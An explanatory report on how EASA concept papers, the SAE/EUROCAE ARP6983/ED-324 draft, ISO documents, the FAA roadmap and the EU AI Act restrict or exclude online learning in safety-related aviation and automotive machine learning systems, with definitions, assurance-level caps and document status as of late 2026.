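# How aviation and automotive AI guidance restricts or excludes online learning

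## What online learning is, and what kinds of document restrict it

Online learning is machine learning that continues while a system is in operational use. The system keeps adjusting to new data, so it can behave differently after a year of service than it did on the first day. Engineers who build machine learning into aircraft and cars usually train and test a model in a development environment, then freeze it before installation, so that it stays unchanged until they replace it. Much of the safety guidance for aircraft, air traffic systems and road vehicles covers only these frozen models. How far that rules out online learning depends on the wording and the kind of document, since most of these texts are not law.

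### Parameters, training and inference

Take a camera on the nose of an aircraft, connected to a model that finds the runway in each image. (A model of the same design, trained on other pictures, could find pedestrians in front of a car.) The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, defines such a model in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, as "a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs". The input x is the grid of pixel values. The output y is the position of the runway's corners, or a signal that no runway is in view. The parameters, usually written θ, are the numbers inside the function that determine how one turns into the other:

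y = f(x; θ)

A neural network's parameters are mostly weights, the factors by which each unit multiplies the signals it receives. A network can have many millions of them. If the parameters change, the network can produce a different answer for the same image, even though its code has not changed.

Training is the search for good values of θ. Engineers collect images in which people have marked the runway. A learning algorithm runs the model on these images, a cost function L measures how far the outputs are from the marks, and the algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L. In the most common method, each step has the form θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The engineers choose η themselves, and EASA calls such settings hyper-parameters to distinguish them from the weights that training produces. Learning from marked examples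 is called supervised learning. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for structure in unmarked data.

Inference is the use of the finished function to compute an output from an image. During inference θ stays the same, even if the system processes images for years. Between training and inference, engineers convert the trained model to suit the computer that will run it. This conversion may round the weights, so the weights in the aircraft may differ from those in the laboratory. It does not count as online learning because it happens before the system enters service.

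### Offline and online learning

SAE International, a US engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, have run a joint committee on artificial intelligence since 2019. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is numbered ER-022 by EUROCAE and AIR6988 by SAE. In offline learning, as the report's scope note describes it, engineers train the model on historical data in a dedicated learning environment, and "learning functionality is turned-off" when they put the model into a production system. The production system may collect data, but any further learning happens in the learning environment, and its results reach service only as a new version of the system. An online system continues to learn and adapt its operation while in production. The committee left online systems for later work.

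EASA makes the same distinction based on the model's parameters. In offline learning, the model is frozen at the end of development, so its parameters stay fixed from installation until the next version. In online learning, the parameters change continuously as the model learns from data acquired in operation. For example, two aircraft may leave the factory with identical models in their runway cameras. If the models are frozen, they will still be identical a year later. But if each model learns from its own aircraft's routes, the two will differ from each other and from the model the engineers tested.

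The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) prefer the term "continuous learning". Their vocabulary standard 22989, *Information technology* (2022), defines it as incremental training that "takes place on an ongoing basis during the operation phase", and gives "continual learning" and "lifelong learning" as synonyms. Their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), adopts the terms of 22989, including this definition. EASA treats "continual" and "adaptive" learning as other names for online learning.

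These definitions overlap but differ. The ISO and IEC definition specifies when training happens but not where. It could arguably cover a carmaker that trains its pedestrian model a little further on a server every night while its cars are on the road, even if no car receives a new model for months. Under the SAE and EUROCAE description, the same training is offline learning. The important fact for approval is whether the parameters of the model in service can change without a new version.

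### Reinforcement learning, retraining and recording

Reinforcement learning is a way of training in which a program, called an agent, acts in some environment and receives rewards or penalties for the effects of its actions. The algorithm updates the agent's parameters from this trial and error. An agent trained this way does not have to keep learning in service. For example, engineers who want a controller that uses the runway camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline can let it steer through a million simulated landings, reward it for staying close to the line, then fix its parameters and install it. It receives no rewards in flight and learns nothing there. The runway detector, although trained by supervised learning, would be an online learner if it compared its estimates with the satellite position after each landing and corrected its own parameters.

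The standards bodies also treat reinforcement learning and online learning separately. EASA lists them as separate limits on Issue 02 of the concept paper. Two years later, EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to the draft of the next issue. The SAE and EUROCAE committee is preparing a separate report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027 according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee.

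Retraining also changes the parameters, but in steps that people control. Engineers gather new images, such as runways under snow, train a new version offline, test it, and obtain whatever approval it needs before it replaces the old one. Each version is frozen while it is in use, so a fleet whose model is updated this way four times a year is not using online learning.

A system that only records data is not learning either. ISO and IEC use the term "production data" for the data that a deployed system encounters and processes in operation. A camera that saves every image it processes accumulates production data but does not change θ. EASA's framework includes data recording, both for continuous safety monitoring and for investigating accidents and incidents.

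### Approval and assurance levels

A safety-related system, by the IEC definition reproduced in TR 5469, carries out the functions needed to reach or maintain a safe state. To have one approved for an aircraft, the manufacturer first agrees with the authority which requirements apply. It then describes what the system is for and where it will operate, works out the consequences of failure, and supplies evidence that the design meets the requirements. Much of the evidence for a machine learning system concerns data. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking applicants how they selected and labelled their datasets, whether validation covers abnormal and edge cases, and how they will detect declining performance and data drift after deployment. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work of finding and correcting errors in a learning process and showing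 that the result meets its requirements. The approval applies to a particular design, and a change to that design must itself be classified and approved. The procedures for road vehicles are different: European authorities grant type approval, while manufacturers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal standards. But the engineering logic is similar, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) also deals with building a convincing argument that no unreasonable risk remains.

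The amount of evidence an applicant must supply depends on the assurance level, which grades the rigour required by how serious a failure would be. For aircraft, development assurance levels (DAL) run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Air traffic software has its own levels (SWAL), and some ground equipment uses another scale (AL). Level 1 is the strictest in both. The automotive scale (ASIL) runs in the opposite direction, with requirements rising from A to D, and the general industrial scale (SIL) rises from 1 to 4.

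EASA already uses these levels to keep frozen models out of the most critical functions. It applies them to the ML constituent, the bounded set of hardware and software that contains one or more models together with the processing before and after them. For supervised learning, it will at first accept only constituents with no item at DAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1 to 3. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only DAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes assign a lower level to each of two independent items that back each other up, but EASA does not allow this for items inside an ML constituent. A runway camera that gives the pilot a cross-check might therefore qualify, but one that alone guides the aircraft to the ground in fog would almost certainly not, even with a frozen model.

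### What force the documents have

Binding regulations are the highest level of European aviation law, chiefly the Basic Regulation of 2018 and its implementing rules. EASA supplements them with certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Applicants who follow an acceptable means of compliance can count on the authority to recognize it, but they may use another method if they show that it achieves the same end.

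A concept paper ranks below all of these. EASA wrote that its own concept paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", and offered it as an early view of what the agency is likely to expect. The paper can still affect an individual project, because EASA may invoke it through a Certification Review Item, the record in which the agency and an applicant settle a novel or disputed point.

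Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, of 10 November 2025, is closer to regulation. In it, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal has no force until EASA adopts it, and consultation can change the text. Comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far set out its approach in a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which plans the agency's own work and places no duties on applicants.

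SAE publishes both information reports and recommended practices. AIR6988 is an information report. The rationale in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes it as a gap analysis, a list of concerns to resolve before anyone can write a means of compliance. A recommended practice sets out a process for companies to follow. It is voluntary, but it can become the normal route to approval once authorities recognise it, as the FAA and EASA did with the airborne software standard DO-178C. The committee is preparing a recommended practice for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It released a draft for consultation in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then planned to publish the final version in June 2026, but the target has since moved to 31 December 2026.

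ISO's documents are voluntary too, though a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract. ISO issues a publicly available specification, such as ISO/PAS 8800, when an industry wants a text sooner than the full standards process can deliver one. ISO must convert the specification into another kind of document or withdraw it after six years at most. A specification of this kind can contain requirements, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on conformity, so a carmaker can claim to meet it. TR 5469 is a technical report, which describes risk factors, methods and processes but contains no requirements that a manufacturer could breach.

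### Why "not covered" differs from "forbidden"

An authority refuses applications for anything it prohibits. An applicant may still apply for something that is only excluded from a document's scope, but there is no agreed account of what evidence would be enough. EASA's concept paper contains both kinds of restriction. It uses assurance levels to say which applications the agency "will initially accept", but on online learning it states only what the guidelines cover.

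The exclusion of online learning from EASA's guidelines does not stop a manufacturer from seeking approval for, say, a runway camera that corrects its own weights after every landing. Where existing specifications do not deal adequately with a novel feature, EASA can write a special condition, which is a requirement for that one project, and the two sides can work out how to show compliance in a Certification Review Item. They would have to decide how much the weights may change, which tests new weights must pass before the camera uses them, what the system does when a test fails, and what it records for investigators. They would have little precedent to work from, and the manufacturer would have no guarantee of approval. EASA does not guarantee approval even to applicants who follow the guidelines for a system they cover.

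The cost and uncertainty of such a negotiation may deter a company as effectively as a ban if it could use a frozen model instead. Legally, though, the authority has to lift a ban before anyone can proceed, whereas a single applicant with good enough evidence can get past a gap in the guidance. A gap is a smaller obstacle in the automotive industry. A carmaker cannot cite ISO/PAS 8800 to support a feature outside the document's scope, but it can argue by other means that the feature is safe, provided the vehicle meets the regulations of the country where it is sold.

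In early December 2026 the main documents stood as follows.

| Document | Publisher | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | EASA | March 2024 | Published; not definitive guidance |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | EASA | June 2026 | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA | November 2025 | Proposed specifications; comments closed March 2026 |
| AIR6988 / ER-022 | SAE International and EUROCAE | April 2021 | Published information report |
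| ARP6983 / ED-324 | SAE International and EUROCAE | Not yet published | Draft recommended practice; target 31 December 2026 |
| *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* | FAA | 2024 | Published plan |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | December 2024 | Published specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO/IEC | January 2024 | Published technical report |

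## How EASA limits its guidance to models frozen at approval

EASA has limited its machine learning guidance to frozen models since its first concept paper in 2021. It did so because it had concluded in a 2020 roadmap that learning in operation did not fit the way it certifies aircraft. EASA has since extended the guidance to more types of learning and more automation, and has begun to turn it into formal specifications. The 2024 revision kept the limit on online learning, and the draft specifications probably do too.

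### The 2020 roadmap

EASA (2020) set out its first plans in *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0*, shortly after receiving its first applications for projects with a small machine learning element. One chapter lists the obstacles to trusting machine learning systems, most of which also affect frozen models. A neural network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, but engineers may find it hard to predict or explain its output for a new input, because that depends on how the input relates to the training data. Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the output. The usual methods of development assurance, which trace software back to written requirements, work poorly when the behaviour comes from a dataset.

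The last obstacle on the list is "adaptive learning processes". EASA expected that real-time learning in operations would make assuring "ever-changing software" far more complex. It called such learning "incompatible with current certification processes" and said it would require large changes to regulations and guidance.

This strong statement describes the certification processes of the time and does not prohibit anything. EASA presented the roadmap as a starting point for discussion with industry, and called online learning a complex issue that "may require to be bounded". It also thought convolutional networks, the usual choice for image recognition, were manageable "if properly bounded". The roadmap lists adaptivity, retraining and changes to the training data among the subjects that learning assurance would have to address, so EASA meant to return to online learning. However, the timetable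 has no date for it. Guidance is scheduled by degree of automation, starting with assistance to humans in 2021 and reaching more autonomous machines in 2024.

EASA was more optimistic about frozen models because it considered the existing rules for aircraft design to be an open framework for machine learning. It thought even CS 25.1309, the paragraph on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, could remain valid if new standards and means of compliance filled the gaps. A manufacturer with a frozen model therefore needed new ways to show compliance with existing rules, whereas EASA expected to have to change the rules themselves for online learning.

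### Issue 01 of the concept paper

In December 2021, EASA published its first detailed guidance, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, which is Issue 01 of the concept paper. It applies to any system with a machine learning model that affects safety or environmental protection under the Basic Regulation. This includes aircraft equipment, air traffic tools, maintenance planning, the monitoring of pilot training and the detection of birds around airports. Section C.1 limits the guidance in all these domains to models frozen at approval. A maintenance program that predicts corrosion and updates its own model after every inspection would fall outside it, as would a self-correcting runway camera.

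Issue 01 covers only Level 1 applications that use supervised, offline learning, with the model "'frozen' at the time of approval". It does not cover "adaptive or online learning processes".

The levels describe how much the system does without a person. At Level 1 the system assists a human, who makes the decisions and carries them out. For example, a runway camera might outline the runway on the pilot's display. At Level 2 the system can choose and carry out actions itself, but the user oversees everything and can override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority, with a human monitoring from a distance or not involved at all. These levels are independent of online learning, so a camera that only outlines the runway is at Level 1 whether or not its weights change in service.

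The phrase "at the time of approval" sets the limit more precisely than EASA's 2020 roadmap, which defined an adaptive system as one that continues to learn "in real-time operation". Issue 01 does not cover a camera that stores images during the day and adjusts its weights in the hangar at night, because its model is no longer the one EASA approved. Under the roadmap's definition, a manufacturer could argue that the camera is not adaptive because it does not learn in real time.

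EASA gives no reason alongside this limit, but the order of the work in Issue 01 suggests one. The applicant first plans the learning process and sets requirements for the ML constituent, then prepares the data, trains and validates the model, and verifies the learning process. Next, the applicant converts the trained model for the computer that will run it and verifies the converted version, before checking the whole constituent against the system's requirements. Configuration management tracks the versions. Every test result in this sequence applies to one set of parameters, so if the camera's model changed its weights after a landing, the results on file would no longer describe the model in the aircraft.

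An applicant could in principle repeat the later steps after every change, but Issue 01 does not explain how a system in service would do so. EASA promised to extend the guidance to other types of learning and to publish documents on Levels 2 and 3 within about three years. Its list of limits includes no such promise for online learning.

Although the concept paper is not binding, EASA soon began to use it. The agency published its first special condition on the trustworthiness of machine learning systems in April 2022. A year later it was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, and the first Level 1 applications were going through certification in general aviation, which includes private and light aircraft. An applicant with an online learning system would have found no corresponding objectives to follow.

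### Roadmap 2.0 takes a harder line

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, published in May 2023, mostly repeats the 2020 passage on adaptive learning. EASA again called real-time learning incompatible with current certification processes and expected large changes to the rules. Only the conclusion changed, from saying that the issue "may require to be bounded" to saying that it required "a strong limitation for safety-related systems".

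This passage is the closest EASA came to announcing a ban in either roadmap, but it is a statement of policy in a document published for information only. It also covers only safety-related systems, so an airline could still let a model that forecasts ticket sales learn continuously. EASA included the passage in a list of challenges for future versions of the concept paper, so it had not settled the question.

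EASA's stated reason had not changed in three years. The agency expected that providing assurance for software that keeps changing would be very complex. It cited no accident, failed trial or rejected application, and it did not name the regulations that would have to change. The passage is therefore better evidence of the agency's thinking than of test results.

### Three limits in Issue 02

EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, for comment in February 2023. The draft still covered only supervised learning, and EASA planned to add unsupervised and reinforcement learning in the following release. The final version, published in March 2024, added unsupervised learning earlier than planned but left reinforcement learning for later.

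Section C.1 of the final EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets three separate limits:

- **AI level.** The guidelines cover Levels 1 and 2, "but not covering yet Level 3".
- **Type of learning.** They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, but not other types such as reinforcement learning.
- **Offline learning only.** They cover models "'frozen' at the time of approval, but not online learning processes".

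A system has to meet all three limits. Only the limit on AI level includes the word "yet", and EASA promised a document on Level 3 within two years. It also promised to address reinforcement learning in an update. It made no such promise about online learning, and again gave no reason for the limit. Only the roadmaps explain why EASA leaves online learning out and suggest that the agency might take it up later.

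Issue 02 drops the word "adaptive", which appeared beside "online" in Issue 01. This probably changes nothing, since Roadmap 2.0 defines adaptive learning as learning during operations and refers the reader to online learning. It may even prevent a misunderstanding, because Issue 02 expects systems that work in a team with a human to be adaptive in a different sense. In the upper half of Level 2, the pilot and the system can redistribute tasks between them during a flight. For example, the system might manage speed during the cruise and also take over the flaps during the climb. The full set of tasks that the system may receive stays fixed. A frozen model can adapt in this way because reassigning tasks does not require changing its weights.

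### How the assurance-level caps differ

Separately from the three limits, Issue 02 caps the assurance level of ML constituents, as described in the previous section. These caps restrict how serious the consequences of a failure may be, even for frozen models that the guidance otherwise fully covers.

EASA explained the caps much better than it explained the offline limit. It capped supervised learning because it had little experience of how its guidance worked in operation, and there was still no agreed means of compliance for some of the harder objectives at the highest levels. It set the cap for unsupervised learning one level lower because the methods were even less mature. EASA gives the example of the generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. Without a credible bound, good test results are weak evidence of how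 the model will perform on later flights.

The wording of the caps became firmer between the two issues. EASA wrote in 2021 that it "anticipates a limitation" for the most critical functions, and in 2024 that it "will initially accept only" applications below the cap. In both issues it committed to revisiting the restriction once it had gained experience with machine learning. This suggests that a record of safe operation and accepted methods for the missing objectives would help to lift a cap. EASA gives no similar indication of what would help to lift the offline limit. Service experience with frozen models would also be only partial evidence about models that change, because it would not show whether a model remains acceptable after changing its own parameters.

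### A frozen model trained by reinforcement learning

The runway-centreline controller from the previous section, a reinforcement learner with fixed parameters, shows that the limits apply separately. If it steers the aircraft while the pilot watches and can take over at any moment, it is a Level 2 system and so within the limit on AI level. It also meets the offline limit because its parameters are fixed. It falls outside the guidance only because it uses reinforcement learning. Under Issue 01, its AI level would also have excluded it.

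The table applies the three limits of Issue 02 to this controller and to four other imaginary systems.

| System | AI level | Type of learning | Offline only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detector, supervised, frozen, display for the pilot | Covered (Level 1) | Covered | Covered |
| Centreline controller, reinforcement learning, frozen, pilot oversees and can override | Covered (Level 2) | Not covered | Covered |
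| The same frozen controller with full authority and no pilot oversight | Not covered (Level 3) | Not covered | Covered |
| Runway detector, supervised, corrects its weights after each landing | Covered (Level 1) | Covered | Not covered |
| Centreline controller that goes on learning from rewards in flight, pilot oversees and can override | Covered (Level 2) | Not covered | Not covered |

EASA stated its assurance-level caps only for supervised and unsupervised learning, so they do not directly apply to the reinforcement learner. The agency would probably not be more permissive toward a technique it had not yet addressed. A controller that could run an aircraft off the runway at high speed might well need DAL A or B, and EASA would not accept even a supervised model at those levels.

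Its makers could still use Issue 02's chapter on trustworthiness analysis, where EASA asks applicants to identify the users, describe how and where the system will operate, and assess its safety, security and ethical aspects. EASA wrote that these objectives apply to all learning approaches, including reinforcement learning. But the makers would lack guidance on learning assurance, such as how to show that millions of simulated landings represent real ones.

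EASA did not mention online learning in that passage. The makers of the self-correcting camera would still have to answer many of the same questions, because the camera has users and operating conditions whether or not its weights change. But if the weights do change, the safety assessment would have to cover later behaviour that nobody has tested yet, and Issue 02 has no objectives for that.

### NPA 2025-07

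Issue 02 matters beyond its own status because EASA is basing regulation on it. In *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742, EASA stated that it would base the work on Issue 02. The task requires the agency to propose a general framework, write generic means of compliance and guidance, adapt the rules of the aviation domains named in the EU's AI Act, and then do the same for other domains such as aerodromes. The regulations to be amended include those on initial airworthiness, air operations, drones, air traffic management and controller licensing. A limit in the general framework could therefore apply to almost every part of civil aviation.

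NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, contains the general framework and clearly keeps two of the limits in Issue 02. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) described a framework for Levels 1 and 2 that includes supervised and unsupervised learning.

For the offline limit there is a less direct source. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-industry blog, the provision on scope is numbered DS.AI.010, where DS stands for detailed specifications. The blog names four exclusions:

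- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- online learning systems
- hybrid AI with a high impact on safety
- AI verification tools whose results no human checks independently

Hybrid AI combines machine learning with other techniques, such as reasoning from explicit rules.

The blog's account is plausible, because one would expect a proposal based on Issue 02 to exclude online learning. But the blog only paraphrases the exclusion and gives no reason for it, so both the wording and the reason remain unconfirmed. The wording matters, for example, for a camera that updates itself only in the hangar. If DS.AI.010 excludes learning "during operation", the manufacturer could argue that the proposal still covers the camera. If it requires a model frozen at approval, as Issue 02 does, the camera is excluded.

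120magl lists the exclusion of online learning under scope, together with the AI levels to which the specifications apply, so it is probably a scope exclusion and not a ban. If EASA adopts the text in this form, a manufacturer of an online learning system would still need a special condition. The blog calls its example of a fully autonomous flight control system "excluded for now". It does not use that phrase about online learning, but AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quoted EASA as wanting a flexible foundation for "future adaptation as technology evolves".

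EASA may also have changed the caps. The 120magl blog describes assurance levels from AL2 to AL6, based on a hazard's severity and likelihood, and gives automated taxiing at AL3 as an example. A cap that excluded only catastrophic failures would be looser than the one in Issue 02, which also keeps supervised learning out of DAL B, the level for failures one step less severe. But the blog does not show how the new scale relates to the old ones, so the comparison is uncertain. If it holds, EASA relaxed a limit it had promised to review, while keeping another it had made no promise to review.

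### What the AI Act adds

EASA wrote the proposal in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. Unlike the proposal, the Act accepts that some high-risk systems, which face its strictest requirements, will go on learning after they enter service. Article 15(4) requires developers of these learning systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. For example, if a runway camera trains on its own confident detections and mistakes a taxiway for a runway, it may learn from the mistake and become more confident the next time. Article 15(4) would require the developer to foresee this and take measures against it.

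Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Online learning would be impossible in practice if every update counted as one, so the Act does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could, for instance, specify which weights may change, by how much, and what level of performance the system must maintain. Changes within these limits would need no new assessment, but the exception would not cover changes beyond them.

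Neither article applies directly to aircraft. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation so that the European Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it adopts further aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. In Roadmap 2.0, EASA described the same mechanism in the draft Act and expected it to affect the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. The requirements therefore apply to manufacturers through aviation law, in the form that the Commission and EASA give them.

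Article 108 carries only Section 2 of the Act over into aviation rules. 120magl lists that section as Articles 8 to 15, so it includes the rule on feedback loops in Article 15(4). It does not include the exception for predetermined changes, which is in Article 43, part of a later section on conformity assessment. Aviation has its own procedures for approving design changes, and EASA could write a similar exception into them, but Article 108 does not require it to.

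The exclusion in DS.AI.010, if 120magl reports it correctly, is compatible with this arrangement. The Act regulates high-risk systems that continue to learn, but it does not entitle anyone to approval of such a system for an aircraft. If EASA's specifications cover only frozen models, the rule on feedback loops has no continued learning to govern. The rule would become important if EASA widened the specifications or if a manufacturer sought a special condition for an online learning system. EASA would then have at least one requirement to start from, but a rule about biased feedback is far from enough to assure such a system, because a model can also get worse by learning from a faulty sensor, without any feedback from its own outputs.

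These provisions come from the AI Act as adopted in 2024. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal published nine days after the NPA, would amend both the Act and the Basic Regulation to simplify the rules.

### Proposed Issue 03 and the second NPA

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, would remove two of the three limits in Issue 02. EASA announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning and explores Level 3 applications, in which the human may be remote or absent. The frozen centreline controller would therefore come within the guidance, possibly without a pilot to oversee it. The draft also adds symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge instead of learning from examples.

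The announcement does not mention online learning. Nor does mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay that summarises the opening chapters of EASA's new 239-page concept paper. It is therefore unconfirmed whether Proposed Issue 03 repeats the offline limit, relaxes it or gives a reason for it. The addition of reinforcement learning does not settle this, since reinforcement learning need not involve learning in service.

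EASA also described the paper as completing the technical scope planned in Roadmap 2.0. That scope consists of machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, statistical approaches and combinations of these. Online learning is a way of using a technique after installation, so EASA could cover every technique on the list and still require the model to be frozen.

mefby describes two other ideas in the paper that might make it easier to gather evidence. In "shadow operations", a system would run alongside normal operations so that its developers could collect real-world data. Such a trial might one day show how an online learner behaves without letting it control anything, although mefby does not make this connection. EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step for a system shown to make operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would decide on the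 reduction, which would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. The reduction would relax the caps for some applications, but the guidance would still exclude the same forms of learning.

Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0, so if the final version keeps the offline limit, EASA has no later issue scheduled in which to remove it. The agency said it would continue to work with industry after the current consolidation phase, which runs from 2024 to 2027 according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Roadmap 2.0 has an entry for 2029 on adapting to further innovation in AI, but that entry does not mention online learning.

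The text may still change. The comment period ended in August 2026, and EASA's consultation page calls the paper a proposed issue and shows no outcome. The scope could change too, as EASA added unsupervised learning to Issue 02 between the consultation draft and the final version.

The formal rules are also unfinished. AVweb reported that the second NPA, which EASA planned for 2026, had not appeared by September, and EASA listed only NPA 2025-07 in its paper for that month's conference of Asia-Pacific regulators. Whether EASA has published it since is unconfirmed. The second proposal will matter for online learning because it deals with individual aviation domains, which differ greatly. An airport bird detector and a flight control system could both learn in service, but a human would have more time to notice and correct a mistake by the detector. EASA could keep one exclusion for all domains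 or start making exceptions where the risk is lowest.

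## How the SAE and EUROCAE standard and the FAA roadmap treat models that keep learning

EASA's proposed specifications refer to ARP6983/ED-324, a draft industry standard that a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been writing for several years. Like EASA's own guidance, the draft covers only models that stay fixed in service. The committee considers that excluding online learning reduces risk, while EASA's concept papers give no reason for the limit. The FAA also puts fixed models first, but it has described more fully than the committee what assuring a model that keeps learning would require. Both have put online learning behind other work without setting a date for it, though neither has ruled it out permanently.

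### The committee and its Statement of Concerns

SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have worked as one body since June 2019. In the conference talk *EUROCAE WG114*, three of the group's leaders, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), said the group had more than 500 engineers and researchers from manufacturers, airlines, suppliers and authorities, including the FAA and EASA. The regulators who will decide whether to accept the standard have therefore helped to write it. EUROCAE said in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it wants authorities to recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

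The committee's first report, AIR6988/ER-022, *Statement of Concerns*, compares the existing standards for aviation software, hardware and systems with the way engineers develop machine learning, and sets out what a new standard would have to add. Nearly all the concerns apply to frozen models too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, give a good example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Software testers normally measure how much of a program their tests have exercised. In a neural network, almost every unit takes part in computing every output, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and the measure is almost useless. The committee had to find replacements for measures like this before it could assure any neural network, including a frozen one.

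The committee therefore restricted both the report and the planned standard to offline learning. It wrote in the scope note of the EUROCAE edition, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec reproduces, that online learning is "not out of scope for SAE-G34", but that it would not consider such systems "until after publication of this document and its related standard".

The note rules out work on online learning until both the Statement of Concerns and the related standard are published. The Statement appeared in April 2021, but the standard is still a draft. The committee said it might take up online learning once both are published, but it did not promise to.

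In 2021, Gabreau and colleagues showed a schedule with issue 1 of the standard, on offline learning, planned for 2022 and issue 2, on "Other AI Technologies", planned for 2024.

The committee has finished one other report, a taxonomy of AI techniques numbered AIR6987 by SAE and ER-027 by EUROCAE. In its December announcement, EUROCAE (2024) said the taxonomy is meant to clarify the language people in aviation use about AI. SAE and EUROCAE describe it as "not intended to provide guidance, objectives, or safety considerations". How it classifies a technique therefore does not affect whether an authority would approve a system that uses it.

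### What the draft standard covers, and why

The committee presented Draft 7 of the standard at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit issue 1 to "non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", up to assurance levels DAL C, AL 3 or SWAL 2. "Non-adaptive" means that the machine learning does not change in operation. The draft applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. It leaves out information security and human factors, and the committee is preparing separate reports on those.

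The offline limit dates from the start of the project. The limit to supervised learning seems to have come later, since the 2021 schedule described issue 1 only as machine learning with offline learning. The cap on assurance levels matches EASA's cap on supervised learning for aircraft, but is one step looser for air traffic systems, where EASA's cap is SWAL 3 and AL 4.

To find out whether the cap applies, the developer carries out a functional hazard assessment, which lists the system's functions and the consequences if each one fails. If the result is above the cap, the developer cannot use the standard. The committee said the cap was meant to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

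The same list explains that allowing only supervised offline learning "limits risk by preventing online learning and limiting system integration ...".

The committee's reason is very brief, though EASA gave no such reason beside the offline limit in its concept papers. The slides do not identify the risk, estimate its size or cite a trial in which an online learner went wrong. The committee counts the absence of online learning as a safeguard, along with the hazard assessment and the cap.

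The word "preventing" also suggests more force than a recommended practice has. The limit only means that the developer of an online learner could not cite the standard as evidence that the system is safe.

The committee also wrote in the slides that a deployed machine learning model "is software and is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This helps to explain why it regards a fixed model as safer. A correct model may still have open problem reports, which record known faults that remain when the software is approved. It may also give some wrong answers, because the committee equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting a certain amount of error.

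Suppose the requirements allow a runway detector to miss one runway in 5,000. A detector that misses one in 10,000 is correct. If it then adjusts its weights in service and begins to miss one in 4,000, it becomes incorrect, possibly months before anyone notices. The committee's two categories, correct and incorrect, don't include a model that passed its tests in March, has changed since and would probably pass them again. This premise can be challenged, but if it is accepted, every change of weights raises the question of qualification again.

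The premise is easier to apply to frozen models than is often assumed. The aviation news service The Air Current points out in its glossary of AI certification that a frozen model running on suitable hardware can be deterministic. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the working group's task, instead attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems in general. If a frozen model is deterministic, a test that it passed before approval would give the same result a year later, whereas an online learner may detect the runway in an image and then miss it in the identical image a few months later.

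### How the life cycle depends on a fixed model

Like EASA's guidance, the standard centres on the ML constituent, which the committee treats as "a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent may contain several items, such as a processor that prepares images and a chip that runs the network, or it may be only part of an item, such as a network inside a larger program. Its boundary separates the parts that need new methods from those that engineers can develop under existing standards. Engineers working on the parts outside the boundary rely on the constituent to meet its requirements. If the model kept changing, they could not be sure that the constituent still met them.

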